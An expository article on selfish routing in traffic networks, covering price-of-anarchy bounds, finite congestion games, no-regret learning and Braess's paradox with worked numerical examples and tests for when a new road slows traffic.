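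Roughgarden and Tardos's *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* restates a result of Beckmann and his colleagues and of Dafermos and Sparrow: the optimum is the equilibrium of an imaginary network in which each road's travel time is its marginal cost. Beckmann's potential for that network is the total travel time of the real one. Any program that finds equilibria, by the Frank–Wolfe method or another, will therefore find the optimum if the user replaces each road's travel-time curve with its marginal-cost curve. For the Bureau's curve, the replacement is t0·(1 + 0.75·(v/c)^4). On a road that takes 10 minutes when empty, a driver who joins at capacity spends 11.5 minutes on it and adds 17.5 to the total, so the other drivers are delayed by 6 minutes in all. Charging drivers for the delay they cause has the same effect on real roads as replacing the curves, which is the idea behind congestion tolls.

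Selfish routing causes no loss if every road's travel time is proportional to its load. Marginal cost is then twice the travel time on every road, so the selfish pattern is also the best one. Selfish routing wastes time when roads differ in how much of their travel time comes from traffic. Pigou's pair is an extreme case, since traffic causes all the travel time on the narrow road and none on the wide one.

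### Straight-line curves cost at most a third extra

In 1999, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed comparing the worst equilibrium with the optimum. In their model, users share a set of parallel links, and the planner wants to minimize the load on the busiest one. Roughgarden and Tardos applied the idea to road networks. They proved that if the travel time on every road has the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. This bound holds for any network layout and any number of origins and destinations.

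Their proof takes several lemmas. Roughgarden (2007) gives a much shorter one in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, which he credits to Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses and to a suggestion by Ronen. Let x be the load on each road at equilibrium and y its load at the optimum. Let E and O be the total travel time at equilibrium and at the optimum. All sums are over the roads.

1. As in the proof for Beckmann's potential, no rearrangement of the drivers could lower the total if each road's travel time stayed at its equilibrium value. Hence E = Σ x·t(x) ≤ Σ y·t(x).
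2. The last sum combines optimal loads with equilibrium travel times. To correct for this, write y·t(x) = y·t(y) + y·(t(x) − t(y)). The terms y·t(y) add up to O.
3. For a straight line, the correction y·(t(x) − t(y)) equals a·y·(x − y). With x fixed, the product y·(x − y) is largest when y is half of x, so the correction is at most ax²/4. That is no more than a quarter of x·t(x) = ax² + bx.
4. Adding up over all roads gives E ≤ O + E/4. Therefore ¾E ≤ O, and E/O is at most 4/3.

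The three-road example shows how loose the bound from these steps can be. If each road kept its equilibrium travel time, the optimal pattern would take 65,000 minutes, 2,500 more than E. The correction in step 3 is 5,000 minutes, all on the first road, while a quarter of E is 15,625. The bound alone shows only that the optimum is at least 46,875 minutes, while the actual optimum is 60,000.

An analyst who has computed the equilibrium can get a tighter bound without extra work by stopping step 3 at ax²/4. The bound then subtracts a quarter of the travel time caused by traffic from the equilibrium total. In the example, traffic causes 27,500 of the 62,500 minutes, or 44%, so O is at least 62,500 − 27,500/4 = 55,625 and the ratio is at most about 1.12. In a straight-line model, the price of anarchy cannot be large if drivers spend most of their time covering distance rather than waiting for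 one another.

The original proof is longer but shows where the three quarters come from. Roughgarden and Tardos add the traffic in two halves. Halving every equilibrium load gives the optimum for half the demand, because the marginal cost at load x/2, which is 2a·(x/2) + b, equals the travel time at load x. This half-sized pattern takes at least a quarter of E. Each driver in the remaining half adds at least the marginal cost, which is the equilibrium travel time, so together they add at least half of E and bring the total to at least three quarters. On Pigou's two roads, with 60,000 minutes at equilibrium, both bounds are exact. The first 500 drivers need 15,000 minutes and the other 500 add an hour each, which gives the optimum of 45,000.

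### Why two parallel roads are already the worst case

When drivers choose their routes selfishly, the worst-case ratio is no higher for a large city with thousands of junctions than for a network of two roads.

The shape of the curves entered the short proof only in step 3. For any other family of curves, replace the quarter with β, the largest value that

y·(t(x) − t(y)) / (x·t(x))

can take for any curve in the family and any loads x and y. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β).

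The curve and the loads x and y that produce β can be used to build a network with just two roads. The first road has that curve, and the second always takes t(x) minutes. If x drivers travel, they all use the first road at equilibrium, for a total travel time of x·t(x). A planner who moves x − y of them to the second road leaves their travel time unchanged and saves each of the remaining y drivers t(x) − t(y) minutes. The combined saving is a fraction β of the equilibrium total, so the ratio in this network is at least 1/(1 − β), which is also the upper limit for every network. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, calls such two-road networks Pigou-like.

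In a large network, the proof compares each road separately with a flat alternative, one that is just as quick at equilibrium and whose travel time doesn't change with traffic. Real alternatives are usually less helpful because they slow down as traffic moves to them. Adding junctions, origins and destinations therefore cannot raise the ratio above what one congestible road and one flat road produce.

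The construction needs a road whose travel time is the same however much traffic it carries. Roughgarden shows that if the family of curves includes no such road, many parallel roads can replace it, provided that they take some time even when empty. If every road takes no time when empty, the upper limit still applies but may be higher than the true ratio. For straight lines through zero, this method gives a limit of 4/3, but the true ratio is 1. The 4/3 limit also covers all concave curves, which flatten out as traffic grows, but the curves for real roads steepen.

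### Steeper curves

Many planning models use polynomials, meaning sums of powers of the load. For polynomials of degree at most d whose coefficients are not negative, β is d/(d+1)^((d+1)/d), and the price of anarchy is at most

1 / (1 − d·(d+1)^(−(d+1)/d)).

Pigou's roads reach this limit if the narrow one takes 60·(x/1000)^d minutes when x drivers use it. At equilibrium, all 1,000 drivers take the narrow road and need an hour each, whatever d is, but the lowest possible average travel time falls as d increases.

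| Degree d | Drivers on the narrow road at the optimum | Average minutes at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 45.0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 577 | 36.9 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 630 | 31.7 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 669 | 27.9 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 787 | 17.1 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 955 | 3.3 | 18.3 |

With d = 100, the narrow road has almost no delay until it is nearly full. If a planner sends just 45 people the long way round, the other 955 get through in about 36 seconds. Selfish drivers won't keep to this pattern, because any of the 45 could save 59 minutes by switching back. As d grows, the average travel time at the optimum tends to zero while the equilibrium average stays at an hour. The ratio of equilibrium to optimum grows roughly like d/ln d, so it has no upper limit for travel-time curves in general.

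The Bureau of Public Roads curve has degree 4, so the limit of 2.15 is valid for any network that uses it, but it is much too high. A ratio of 2.15 requires a road with no driving time, and at capacity the Bureau's curve consists mostly of driving time. Keeping only the delay in step 3, as before, gives a far lower limit. If no road carries more than its capacity at equilibrium, delay makes up at most 0.15/1.15, or 13%, of travel time, and the price of anarchy is at most 1.075. If some roads carry up to twice their capacity, the limit is 1.61.

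These figures depend heavily on the constants, so two analysts can get very different bounds on the loss for the same roads and traffic. With Horowitz's 0.83 and 5.5 in place of 0.15 and 4, the bound for roads at or below capacity is 1.38. The bounds are not estimates of the actual ratio, which also varies with demand.

For the queueing curve 1/(u − x), the price of anarchy has no limit as traffic approaches capacity, because the curve then rises faster than any fixed power. Roughgarden gets a finite bound by assuming that total traffic is less than the capacity of the smallest link. If ρ is total traffic divided by that capacity, the worst ratio is

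½·(1 + 1/√(1 − ρ)).

The bound is 1.21 at ρ = 0.5, 2.08 at 0.9 and 5.5 at 0.99, so a data network with plenty of spare capacity loses little by letting its users choose their own routes.

### Comparing the equilibrium with twice the traffic

The ratio can be arbitrarily high, but Roughgarden and Tardos found a guarantee that holds for every continuous travel-time curve that never falls as traffic grows. Total travel time at equilibrium is at most the total for twice as many drivers under the best possible routing. In the example with d = 100, a planner with 2,000 drivers would have to send at least 1,000 down the wide road to avoid overloading the narrow one, so the total would be over 60,000 minutes, the equilibrium total for 1,000 drivers.

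To prove it, take the equilibrium loads x and suppose that no road could be quicker than it is at equilibrium, even with less traffic. Every route between two places would then take at least the equilibrium travel time, however drivers chose their routes, so twice the demand would need at least 2E minutes.

This supposition overstates travel times on roads that carry less than their equilibrium load x. Such a road has fewer than x drivers, and each driver's time is overstated by at most t(x), so the road's total overstatement is at most x·t(x). Over all roads, the overstatement is at most E. The true total for twice the demand is therefore at least 2E − E = E. By the same argument, the optimal total for 1 + γ times the demand is at least γE. With 50% more traffic, for example, the best total travel time a planner can achieve is at least half the equilibrium total.

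Roughgarden and Tardos use this result to recommend doubling the capacity of every link in networks with the queueing curve, instead of controlling the routes. When a link's capacity rises from u to 2u, an item on it at load x waits 1/(2u − x), half the wait on the old link at load x/2. Total delay at equilibrium in the enlarged network therefore equals total delay at equilibrium in the old network with half the traffic. By the theorem, this is no more than the lowest possible total delay in the old network with all the traffic.

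The advice does not apply to roads, where extra lanes reduce delay but don't shorten the distance. With 2,000 drivers on Pigou's original pair, widening the narrow road saves no time, as in the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox. Even doubling its capacity leaves the total travel time at 120,000 minutes. A planner could reduce the total to 105,000 minutes by leaving the roads unchanged and sending 500 drivers down the narrow one.

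### When there are few drivers

All the bounds so far assume negligibly small drivers. With a finite number of drivers, the bound for roads whose travel time rises linearly with traffic increases from 4/3 to 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved this independently in 2005.

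Awerbuch and his colleagues give an example with four drivers in which the ratio reaches 5/2. Two one-way roads, one in each direction, connect each pair of the three towns U, V and W. The two roads that lead to U take no time, and each of the other four takes x minutes when x drivers use it. Every driver can go straight to his destination or detour through the third town.

| Driver | Direct route | Minutes if all go direct | Detour | Minutes if all make detours | Minutes after switching back alone |
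|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U to V | 1 | U–W–V | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | U to W | 1 | U–V–W | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | V to W | 1 | V–U–W | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | W to V | 1 | W–U–V | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | | 10 | |

If everyone makes a detour, nobody can save time by switching alone, so the pattern is an equilibrium. The four drivers spend 10 minutes in total, compared with 4 at the optimum. The optimum is also an equilibrium, and the drivers would choose it if they could talk to each other. The price of anarchy is still 5/2 because it compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum.

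The proof of the upper limit resembles the earlier one, with a change to allow for each driver's own effect on the roads. If a driver switched alone from the equilibrium to his route in the optimum, each road on it would carry at most x + 1 drivers. He has no reason to switch, so his present trip takes no longer than that. When we add this up over all drivers, each road appears once for each of the y drivers who use it in the optimum:

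E ≤ Σ y·t(x + 1).

For non-negative whole numbers x and y, y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². Applying this to every road gives E ≤ (5/3)O + (1/3)E, so E ≤ (5/2)O. The inequality fails for some fractions, such as x = 1.5 with y = 1, so the proof needs the drivers to be indivisible. Equality holds when y is 1 and x is 1 or 2, which are the loads on the four congestible roads in the example.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that the ratio can reach 5/2 with three drivers but can't exceed 2 with two. If all n drivers have the same options, the limit is lower, at (5n − 2)/(2n + 1). This is 1.6 for two drivers, 2.29 for ten, and approaches 5/2 as n grows. Their example that reaches this limit was not a road network, and they did not know whether a road network could reach it. Correa, de Jong and colleagues showed about a decade later that road networks with a single origin and destination can.

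The limit rises with the number of drivers, yet it is only 4/3 in the model with infinitely many, because the limit depends on how many drivers share a road. In the bad examples, the network grows with the number of drivers, so each road still carries few of them. In the four-driver case, no road ever carries more than two. If every road that the optimum uses carries at least m drivers, the extra driver in t(x + 1) adds at most O/m to the total, and the earlier proof gives a limit of (4/3)·(1 + 1/m). With 100 drivers on each road, that is about 1.35. The higher bound matters for laboratory groups and small sets of programs sharing servers, but hardly at all for a motorway.

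The worst-case loss is slightly larger when some drivers bring more traffic than others. Awerbuch and colleagues prove a limit of about 2.618 for this case when each driver must keep to a single route. Their example uses the same three towns, with drivers 1 and 2 each bringing about 1.618 times as much traffic as the others.

Steeper curves increase the worst-case loss much more here than in the model with negligible drivers. For polynomials of degree d, the worst ratio grows at least as fast as d^(d/2), compared with d/ln d in that model. Awerbuch and colleagues point out that the doubled-traffic theorem fails as a result. No fixed multiple of the traffic is enough for polynomials of every degree.

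### Drivers who only learn

A bound on the loss at equilibrium is of little use if drivers never reach equilibrium, and in some congestion games they need exponentially many route switches to get there. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that most known bounds extend beyond equilibrium, because their proofs barely rely on the assumption that drivers have reached it.

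In the proof of the 5/2 bound, equilibrium mattered only once, to establish that no driver gains by switching to his optimal route. The inequality for whole numbers holds for any two traffic patterns. Roughgarden turned this into a definition. Let s be any pattern and s* any other. For each driver i in turn, suppose that he alone switches to his route in s* while everyone else stays put, and note his new travel time, C_i(s*_i, s_−i). The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if these times always satisfy

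Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s),

where C is total travel time and the sum runs over the drivers. If s is an equilibrium, the left side is at least C(s). With μ below 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ)·C(s*). Straight-line games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which yields 5/2 again.

Now suppose the drivers make the same trip every day and never settle into a stable pattern. A driver has no regret if, over a long period, his average travel time is no higher than it would have been on the best single route, given what everybody else did each day. He can achieve this in the long run by following a simple rule, such as choosing routes at random and gradually favouring those that have been quick. He doesn't need to know the network or what the others are planning.

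For T days with patterns s1 to sT, the bound takes three steps:

1. Total travel time over the period is the sum of every driver's daily times.
2. Because nobody has regret, this is at most what the drivers would have needed if each, considered alone, had taken his optimal route every day.
3. By smoothness, that amount is at most λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s) for each day's pattern s, added up over the T days.

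Rearranging as before shows that average total travel time is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. This bound holds even if the traffic pattern keeps changing every day, as long as average regret approaches zero.

The 4/3 bound extends in the same way, since steps 2 and 3 of its proof also hold for any loads x. The three-road example shows why the condition on regret is necessary. When all 2,500 drivers took whichever road had been quicker the day before, their travel times alternated between 35 and 32.5 minutes, an average of 33.75. The optimum is 24 minutes, so drivers without regret could average at most 32. These drivers exceed that limit, and each has large regret, since anyone who had stayed on the first road throughout would have averaged 22.5 minutes.

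The smoothness argument also covers drivers who choose routes at random in equilibrium, and drivers who follow private recommendations that none of them would gain by ignoring. For random choice, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias first proved only a weaker limit of 2.618, because they used average loads, which need not be whole numbers. A smoothness proof applies the inequality to each day's actual traffic pattern, where the loads are whole numbers, so the limit of 5/2 still holds.

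The smoothness method is general, but it still gives tight bounds for congestion games. Roughgarden proved that, for any family of travel-time curves, the best smoothness bound equals the worst ratio that ordinary equilibria can reach.

### How fragile the worst equilibria are

In the four-driver example, every driver in the bad equilibrium could switch to the direct route without losing any time. Hill, Collins and Brown proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (September 2026) that in any game that reaches the highest ratio possible for its family of curves and number of drivers, every driver is likewise indifferent between his route in the worst equilibrium and his route in the optimum. This remains true when the drivers pay tolls that depend only on the road and its traffic.

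The stability margin measures how firmly an equilibrium holds. It is the extra time each driver would need if he alone switched to his route in the best traffic pattern, added up over all drivers and divided by total travel time at equilibrium. Drivers who strongly prefer their equilibrium routes can't be in a very bad equilibrium. With a margin of S, the smoothness argument gives a tighter bound of λ/(1 − μ + S), which Seaton and Brown published in 2023. For straight-line curves, a margin of 0.1 lowers the bound from 2.5 to 2.17. Hill and colleagues use a linear program to compute a bound that is lower still for some margins.

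Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare, since they need finely tuned travel times, and that drivers who choose at random between equally quick routes would tend to escape them. The bad equilibrium in the four-driver example depends on such tuning. If the two empty roads to U took six seconds instead of nothing, drivers 3 and 4 would prefer to go direct, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. The only remaining equilibrium would be the optimum, so the price of anarchy would drop from 2.5 to 1.

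However, the theorem covers only games that reach the limit exactly, and Hill and colleagues did not count how often bad equilibria occur in real or random networks. A small change can also make a bad equilibrium harder to escape. Suppose the roads to U again take no time, but each driver's direct route includes a three-second stretch that no other trip uses. Every driver now strictly prefers his detour, so choosing at random between equally quick routes no longer helps. The bad equilibrium still takes 10 minutes and the optimum takes 4.2, a ratio of 2.38.

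## Testing whether a new road would slow everyone down

In games with few drivers, the worst equilibria tend to depend on ties between routes, and a small change can remove them. The bad equilibrium in Dietrich Braess's network better withstands small changes because every driver strictly prefers his current route. It exists only while one particular road is open.

### Braess's network with 4,000 drivers

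Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are short but clog up, taking x/100 minutes when x drivers use them. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are long and wide, and always take 45 minutes. Each route has one short road and one long one, so the drivers split evenly and everybody needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it needs about 20 minutes to reach A and another 20 from B, which saves him 25 minutes. Others follow. Once all 4,000 drivers use the link, both short roads take 40 minutes and everybody needs 80. A driver who went back to either of the old routes would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

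The new route is the best choice whatever the other drivers do. From A, the link and the short road to End take at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on them, while the long road takes 45. Likewise, going to B through A takes at most 40 minutes, while the direct road takes 45. Game theorists call this a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player has one choice that is best regardless of what the rest do, yet all would be better off if nobody made it.

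A planner who could assign routes would hardly use the link either. If z drivers take it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, each short road carries 2,000 + z/2 drivers, and total travel time is

2·(2,000 + z/2)²/100 + 45·(4,000 − z),

which is lowest at z = 500. The average is then 64.7 minutes, only about 0.3 less than without the link. The 500 drivers on the link need 45 minutes and the others 67.5. So a planner who can neither assign routes nor charge tolls does almost as well by closing the link.

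Braess's own example had six vehicles. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, give the travel times as 10x on the short roads, 50 + x on the long roads and 10 + x on the link, where x is the number of vehicles using the road. Each trip takes 83 units of time without the link. When the link is added, two vehicles use each of the three routes and every trip takes 92. Braess was 29 when a seminar by W. Knödel in Münster in 1967 prompted the work. He did not know of Wardrop's two criteria or the book by Beckmann and his colleagues, but his paper describes counterparts of both the equilibrium and the optimum.

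The same thing can happen with springs, as Cohen and Horowitz showed in 1991. A weight hangs from two springs, one below the other, with a short string joining them. Two longer strings hang slack, one from the ceiling to the top of the lower spring and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because each spring then carries only half of it. Suppose each spring stretches 40 centimetres under the full weight and each slack string is 45 centimetres long. If we ignore the lengths of the short string and the unstretched springs, the weight rises from 80 centimetres below the ceiling to 65.

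### The harm depends on demand

The link is not harmful at every demand.

| Drivers | Minutes without the link | Minutes with the link | Drivers on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 52.5 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 | 4,500 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

With D drivers, the trip takes 45 + D/200 minutes without the link. With it, the trip takes D/50 minutes as long as everyone uses it. The link shortens the trip below 3,000 drivers and lengthens it between 3,000 and 9,000. At 4,500 drivers, the short roads are as slow as the long ones. As demand grows further, enough drivers return to the old routes to keep 4,500 on each short road, so the trip stays at 90 minutes. At 9,000 drivers, the old routes alone put 4,500 on each short road, and nobody uses the link any more.

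Pas and Principio (1997) showed in *Braess' paradox* that, for networks of this shape where travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, the paradox occurs only in an intermediate range of demand. With Braess's own numbers, the range is 2.58 to 8.89 vehicles, so his demand of six vehicles is well inside it.

In *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (2010), Anna Nagurney extended the upper limit to other networks with a formula for how far demand must grow before drivers abandon the harmful route. In Braess's example, each additional vehicle reduces traffic on that route by 9/13 of a vehicle, so the two vehicles using it are gone once demand has risen by 2.89. The formula assumes that every route carries traffic throughout, so it would not work at 4,000 drivers in the example above, where the old routes are empty.

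Nagurney suggests that a "wisdom of crowds" may be at work, but travelers gain nothing from it. In her example, the new road stops slowing them down only because the rest of the network has become just as slow. The trip takes 98.9 units when the paradox disappears, compared with 92 before.

If a new road lengthens journeys at one level of demand, it must shorten them at some lower level. Verbree and Cherukuri (2023) prove this in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand* for networks with a single origin and destination, where travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Beckmann's potential offers a short explanation. Each additional driver raises the lowest possible potential by the equilibrium travel time at that demand, so the lowest potential at a given demand is the sum of the equilibrium travel times at all demands up to it. A new road cannot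 raise this sum, because the old traffic pattern is still possible. If the road lengthens journeys at the highest demand in the sum, it must therefore shorten them at a lower one.

This matters when traffic varies over the day. In the example, the link adds 60,000 minutes of total travel time during one hour with 4,000 drivers, but saves 67,500 minutes in total over two hours with 1,500 drivers each. Closing the link permanently would therefore increase total travel time, while closing it only at rush hour would avoid the added time and keep the savings.

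The new road may also change demand. Suppose 4,000 people make a 65-minute trip, and 100 of them give it up for every minute it gets longer. After the link opens, 3,500 people travel and the trip takes 70 minutes. A model with fixed demand would predict an added delay of 15 minutes instead of 5, and would not account for the 500 people who stop travelling. Nagurney and Nagurney cite a similar example by Hallefjord and colleagues from 1994, in which a new road slows travel and reduces the number of trips.

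### Checking the network's shape

An analyst can sometimes rule out the paradox from the map alone. In *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, Milchtaich (2006) proves that, for a network with one origin and one destination, some travel-time curves produce the paradox if and only if the network contains Braess's diamond with its cross-link. The diamond may have extra junctions along its sides and extra roads around it. Engineers call this shape the Wheatstone network, after the electrical circuit.

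A network that does not contain Braess's network with its link is series-parallel, meaning it can be built from single roads by repeatedly joining two networks end to end or side by side. To test for this, we reverse the construction. We replace any two roads between the same two junctions with one road. We also replace two roads with one if they are the only roads that meet at a junction, unless that junction is the origin or destination. A series-parallel network shrinks to a single road. Braess's network does so without the link, but with the link no roads can be merged, because three roads meet at A and three at B.

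We can see why a series-parallel network is safe from Braess's paradox by comparing its equilibria before and after a new road opens or an old one gets faster, with demand unchanged.

1. At least one route consists entirely of roads that carried traffic before and carry no more now. Where two parts of the network lie side by side, they can't both have gained traffic, so follow one that has not. Where they lie end to end, both carry the full flow as before, so find such a route through each and join them.
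2. Before the change, this route was as quick as any other, because drivers were using every road on it.
3. None of its roads is busier or slower now, so the route takes no longer than before. Drivers at the new equilibrium are on routes at least as quick as this one.

Step 1 fails in Braess's network. The link adds traffic to both short roads, and each of the old routes includes one of them.

The test rules out the paradox in simple networks, such as a motorway with a parallel road, but it will rarely do so in a town. Two adjacent city blocks contain the diamond for a driver crossing them from one corner to the opposite one, with the street between the blocks as the cross-link. Finding the diamond shows only that some travel-time curves and some level of demand would cause the paradox.

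One-way streets complicate the test because some roads lie only on routes that pass through a junction twice. These roads don't matter for the paradox, but finding all of them is computationally hard. In *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox*, Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo (2026) give a method that discards only as many of these roads as it needs to. Its running time grows with the square of the number of roads. They also note that adding a road can make a network vulnerable to the paradox but can never remove a vulnerability that already exists.

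Even in a network vulnerable to the paradox, the position of a new road can rule out a slowdown. A theorem by Lin, Roughgarden and Tardos implies that, with a single origin and destination, a new road that starts at the origin or ends at the destination never lengthens the journey. This is little help in a network with many origins and destinations, because a road that starts at one driver's origin lies in the middle of another's trip.

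### Inefficiency that no closure can cure

Selfish choices can still leave everyone worse off than necessary in a series-parallel network. Milchtaich's example is a seaside town whose visitors choose a beach on Saturday and again on Sunday. If a share x of them goes to the North Beach, each of them suffers an inconvenience of 2x from the crowding. The South Beach is farther away but larger, and its inconvenience is 2 + x when a share x goes there.

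At equilibrium everyone goes to the North Beach on both days, and each person's total cost is 2 + 2 = 4. If half of them went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each person's cost would be 1 for the day in the north and 2½ for the day in the south, or 3½ in total. Everyone would gain within a single trip, whereas drivers on Pigou's two roads could share the benefit only by taking turns on different mornings.

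Closing a beach, or charging everyone who enters it, cannot achieve this. The network is series-parallel because it consists of two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end, and raising costs in such a network never lowers the equilibrium cost. A remedy has to target the combination of choices. Milchtaich shows that charging 1½ for visiting the North Beach on both days, or banning it, lowers the equilibrium cost to 3½. On roads, the ban would be a rule against turning from one particular road into another.

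Rules that treat people differently can also lower everyone's cost. If the town barred half the visitors from the North Beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, everyone's cost would again fall to 3½, even though the town had only taken options away. This is Braess's paradox in a series-parallel network, so the shape test is valid only if all drivers have the same options and judge them alike. Milchtaich proves that when drivers differ, the paradox is impossible only in networks where every route has at least one road that no other route uses.

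### Comparing equilibria with and without the road

If the map does not rule out the paradox, the analyst has to compute. Four comparisons cover most of what a planner needs:

1. Compute the equilibrium with and without the road at the expected demand. The relative gap must be small enough that computational error can't hide the effect.
2. Repeat this for demands from the quietest hour to the busiest one forecast, since the answer may change sign twice.
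3. Compare travel times for each origin and destination as well as the total. A road can help one group and harm another, which is not Braess's paradox but may still be a reason not to build.
4. Compute the optimum with and without the road. If the two are nearly equal, as they are with 4,000 drivers in Braess's network, even ideal tolls would not make the road worth having.

Verbree and Cherukuri offer a test that requires no trial closures, for an existing network with straight-line travel-time curves and a single origin and destination. The test is to plot equilibrium travel time against demand. The line usually gets flatter as drivers spread over more roads. If it gets steeper anywhere, closing some part of the network would shorten journeys at some demand. In the example, each additional 1,000 drivers add 20 minutes at first, nothing between 4,500 and 9,000 drivers, and 5 minutes beyond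 that, so the steepening at 9,000 shows that the paradox occurs. The test doesn't work for travel-time curves that themselves steepen, such as the Bureau of Public Roads curve.

A static model may also underestimate the harm because it ignores the space that queues take up. Thunig and Nagel (2016), in *Braess's paradox in an agent-based transport model*, simulated a version of Braess's network in which a car departs every second for an hour. The two short roads take one minute when clear, the two long ones take ten, and each can release only half the traffic. They varied how much room the short roads had for queues.

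| Simulation | Average minutes per car |
|---|---|
| Link open, ample room for queues | 17.6 |
| Link open, queues spill back past the first junction | 33.0 |
| Link closed | 11.4 |
| Optimum | 11.0 |

When the short roads had ample room for the queue, it grew until the old routes became attractive. After about 17 minutes, hardly anyone used the link and the delay stopped growing. When the roads were shorter, the queue soon reached back past the junction where drivers choose their route. Every driver then had to wait before the junction, and those who reached it still found the link quicker, so nobody switched to the old routes. The delay grew for as long as cars kept arriving. An analyst should therefore use a model that includes queues wherever a queue could reach back to the junction before the new road.

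The planner doesn't have to close the link completely. In another run, Thunig and Nagel put a traffic signal where the link joins the second short road and gave the link one second of green per minute. The average was 11.6 minutes, almost as good as closure.

### How much harm a new road can do

If each road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic, a new road can raise total travel time by at most a third. Drivers could still follow the old equilibrium after the road opens, so the new optimum is no slower than the old equilibrium. The new equilibrium takes at most 4/3 as long as the new optimum, and therefore at most 4/3 as long as the old equilibrium. Braess's network reaches this limit with 4,500 drivers, when the new link raises each driver's trip from 67.5 minutes to 90.

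The same reasoning applies to any bound on the price of anarchy. If an analyst uses the Bureau's curve with its usual constants and no road is over capacity after the new road opens, the new road can't add more than 7.5% to total travel time.

A new road can do more harm when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. Suppose 4,500 drivers use Braess's network and a short road takes 45·(x/4500)^d minutes when x drivers use it. With the link, the trip takes 90 minutes for any d. Without it, the trip takes 67.5 minutes for d = 1, 47.8 for d = 4 and just over 45 for d = 10, so the ratio of the time with the link to the time without it approaches 2 as d grows.

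According to Roughgarden, when there is one origin and one destination, a single new road can at most double everyone's travel time, and k new roads can multiply it by at most k + 1. Only roads that share no junction with each other and touch neither the origin nor the destination count toward k. Each of these roads needs two junctions of its own, so the factor can't exceed n/2 in a network with n junctions. Roughgarden constructed networks of every size that reach this limit. With six junctions, for example, closing two roads can cut everyone's travel time to a third.

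With two origin-destination pairs, the worst-case slowdown grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a single new road can be enough to cause it. The examples rely on delay curves that no engineer would fit to a real road, but they show that no general guarantee is possible without some limit on how steeply delay rises.

### Why it is hard to find the best roads to close

Testing one proposed road takes two equilibrium calculations. Finding the best set of existing roads to close is far harder, because 30 candidate roads can be combined in more than a billion ways. Testing roads one at a time can miss useful closures. For example, if two instant links ran side by side from A to B, closing both would save 4,000 drivers 15 minutes each, but closing only one would change nothing.

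Roughgarden proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it is unlikely to exist. Such a method would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. His proof starts from another problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a network of one-way roads with two entrances and two exits, the task is to decide whether there are a route from entrance 1 to exit 1 and a route from entrance 2 to exit 2 that share no junction.

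To turn the puzzle into a traffic problem, we let all its roads take no time. One of Braess's long roads connects the origin to entrance 1, and a short one connects it to entrance 2. A short road connects exit 1 to the destination, and a long one connects exit 2 to it. We then send 4,500 drivers from the origin to the destination.

If the two separate routes exist, a planner can close every other road in the puzzle. This leaves Braess's network without the link, and everyone needs 67.5 minutes. If they don't, any two such routes meet at a junction where drivers can change from one to the other, as if they had a link. Everyone then needs at least 90 minutes, whichever roads the planner closes.

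A fast program that always came within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best result could tell these two cases apart, and so solve the puzzle. But leaving every road open already guarantees 4/3 when the curves are straight lines, so no fast method has a better worst-case guarantee than doing nothing. In a particular city, a computer can still test closures one by one, or in small groups, and may well find a good one, but this search cannot rule out a better set.

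### How common the paradox is

In *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox*, Steinberg and Zangwill (1983) derived a condition for a new route to cause the paradox and concluded that it is "about as likely to occur as not occur". Verbree and Cherukuri point out that this result depends on the restrictive assumption that the other routes in use stay in use whether the road is open or closed. The assumption fails in the example with 4,000 drivers, because everyone leaves both old routes when the link opens.

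Valiant and Roughgarden (2006) studied random networks in which every pair of junctions is equally likely to be connected. They proved that as the number of junctions grows, the probability approaches 1 that the network contains a set of roads that cause the paradox at some level of demand. Traffic in a large random network behaves much as it does in Braess's four-junction example. The middle of the network has so many roads that drivers can cross it almost without delay, as on Braess's instant link, and congestion builds up near the origin and the destination.

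*Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* (2012) cites both results as evidence that the paradox is widespread. That claim is too strong for real roads, because streets connect neighbouring junctions, while roads in these random networks can join any two places. The theorem also lets the mathematician choose both the demand and the set of roads, whereas a planner usually has one proposed road and a traffic forecast.

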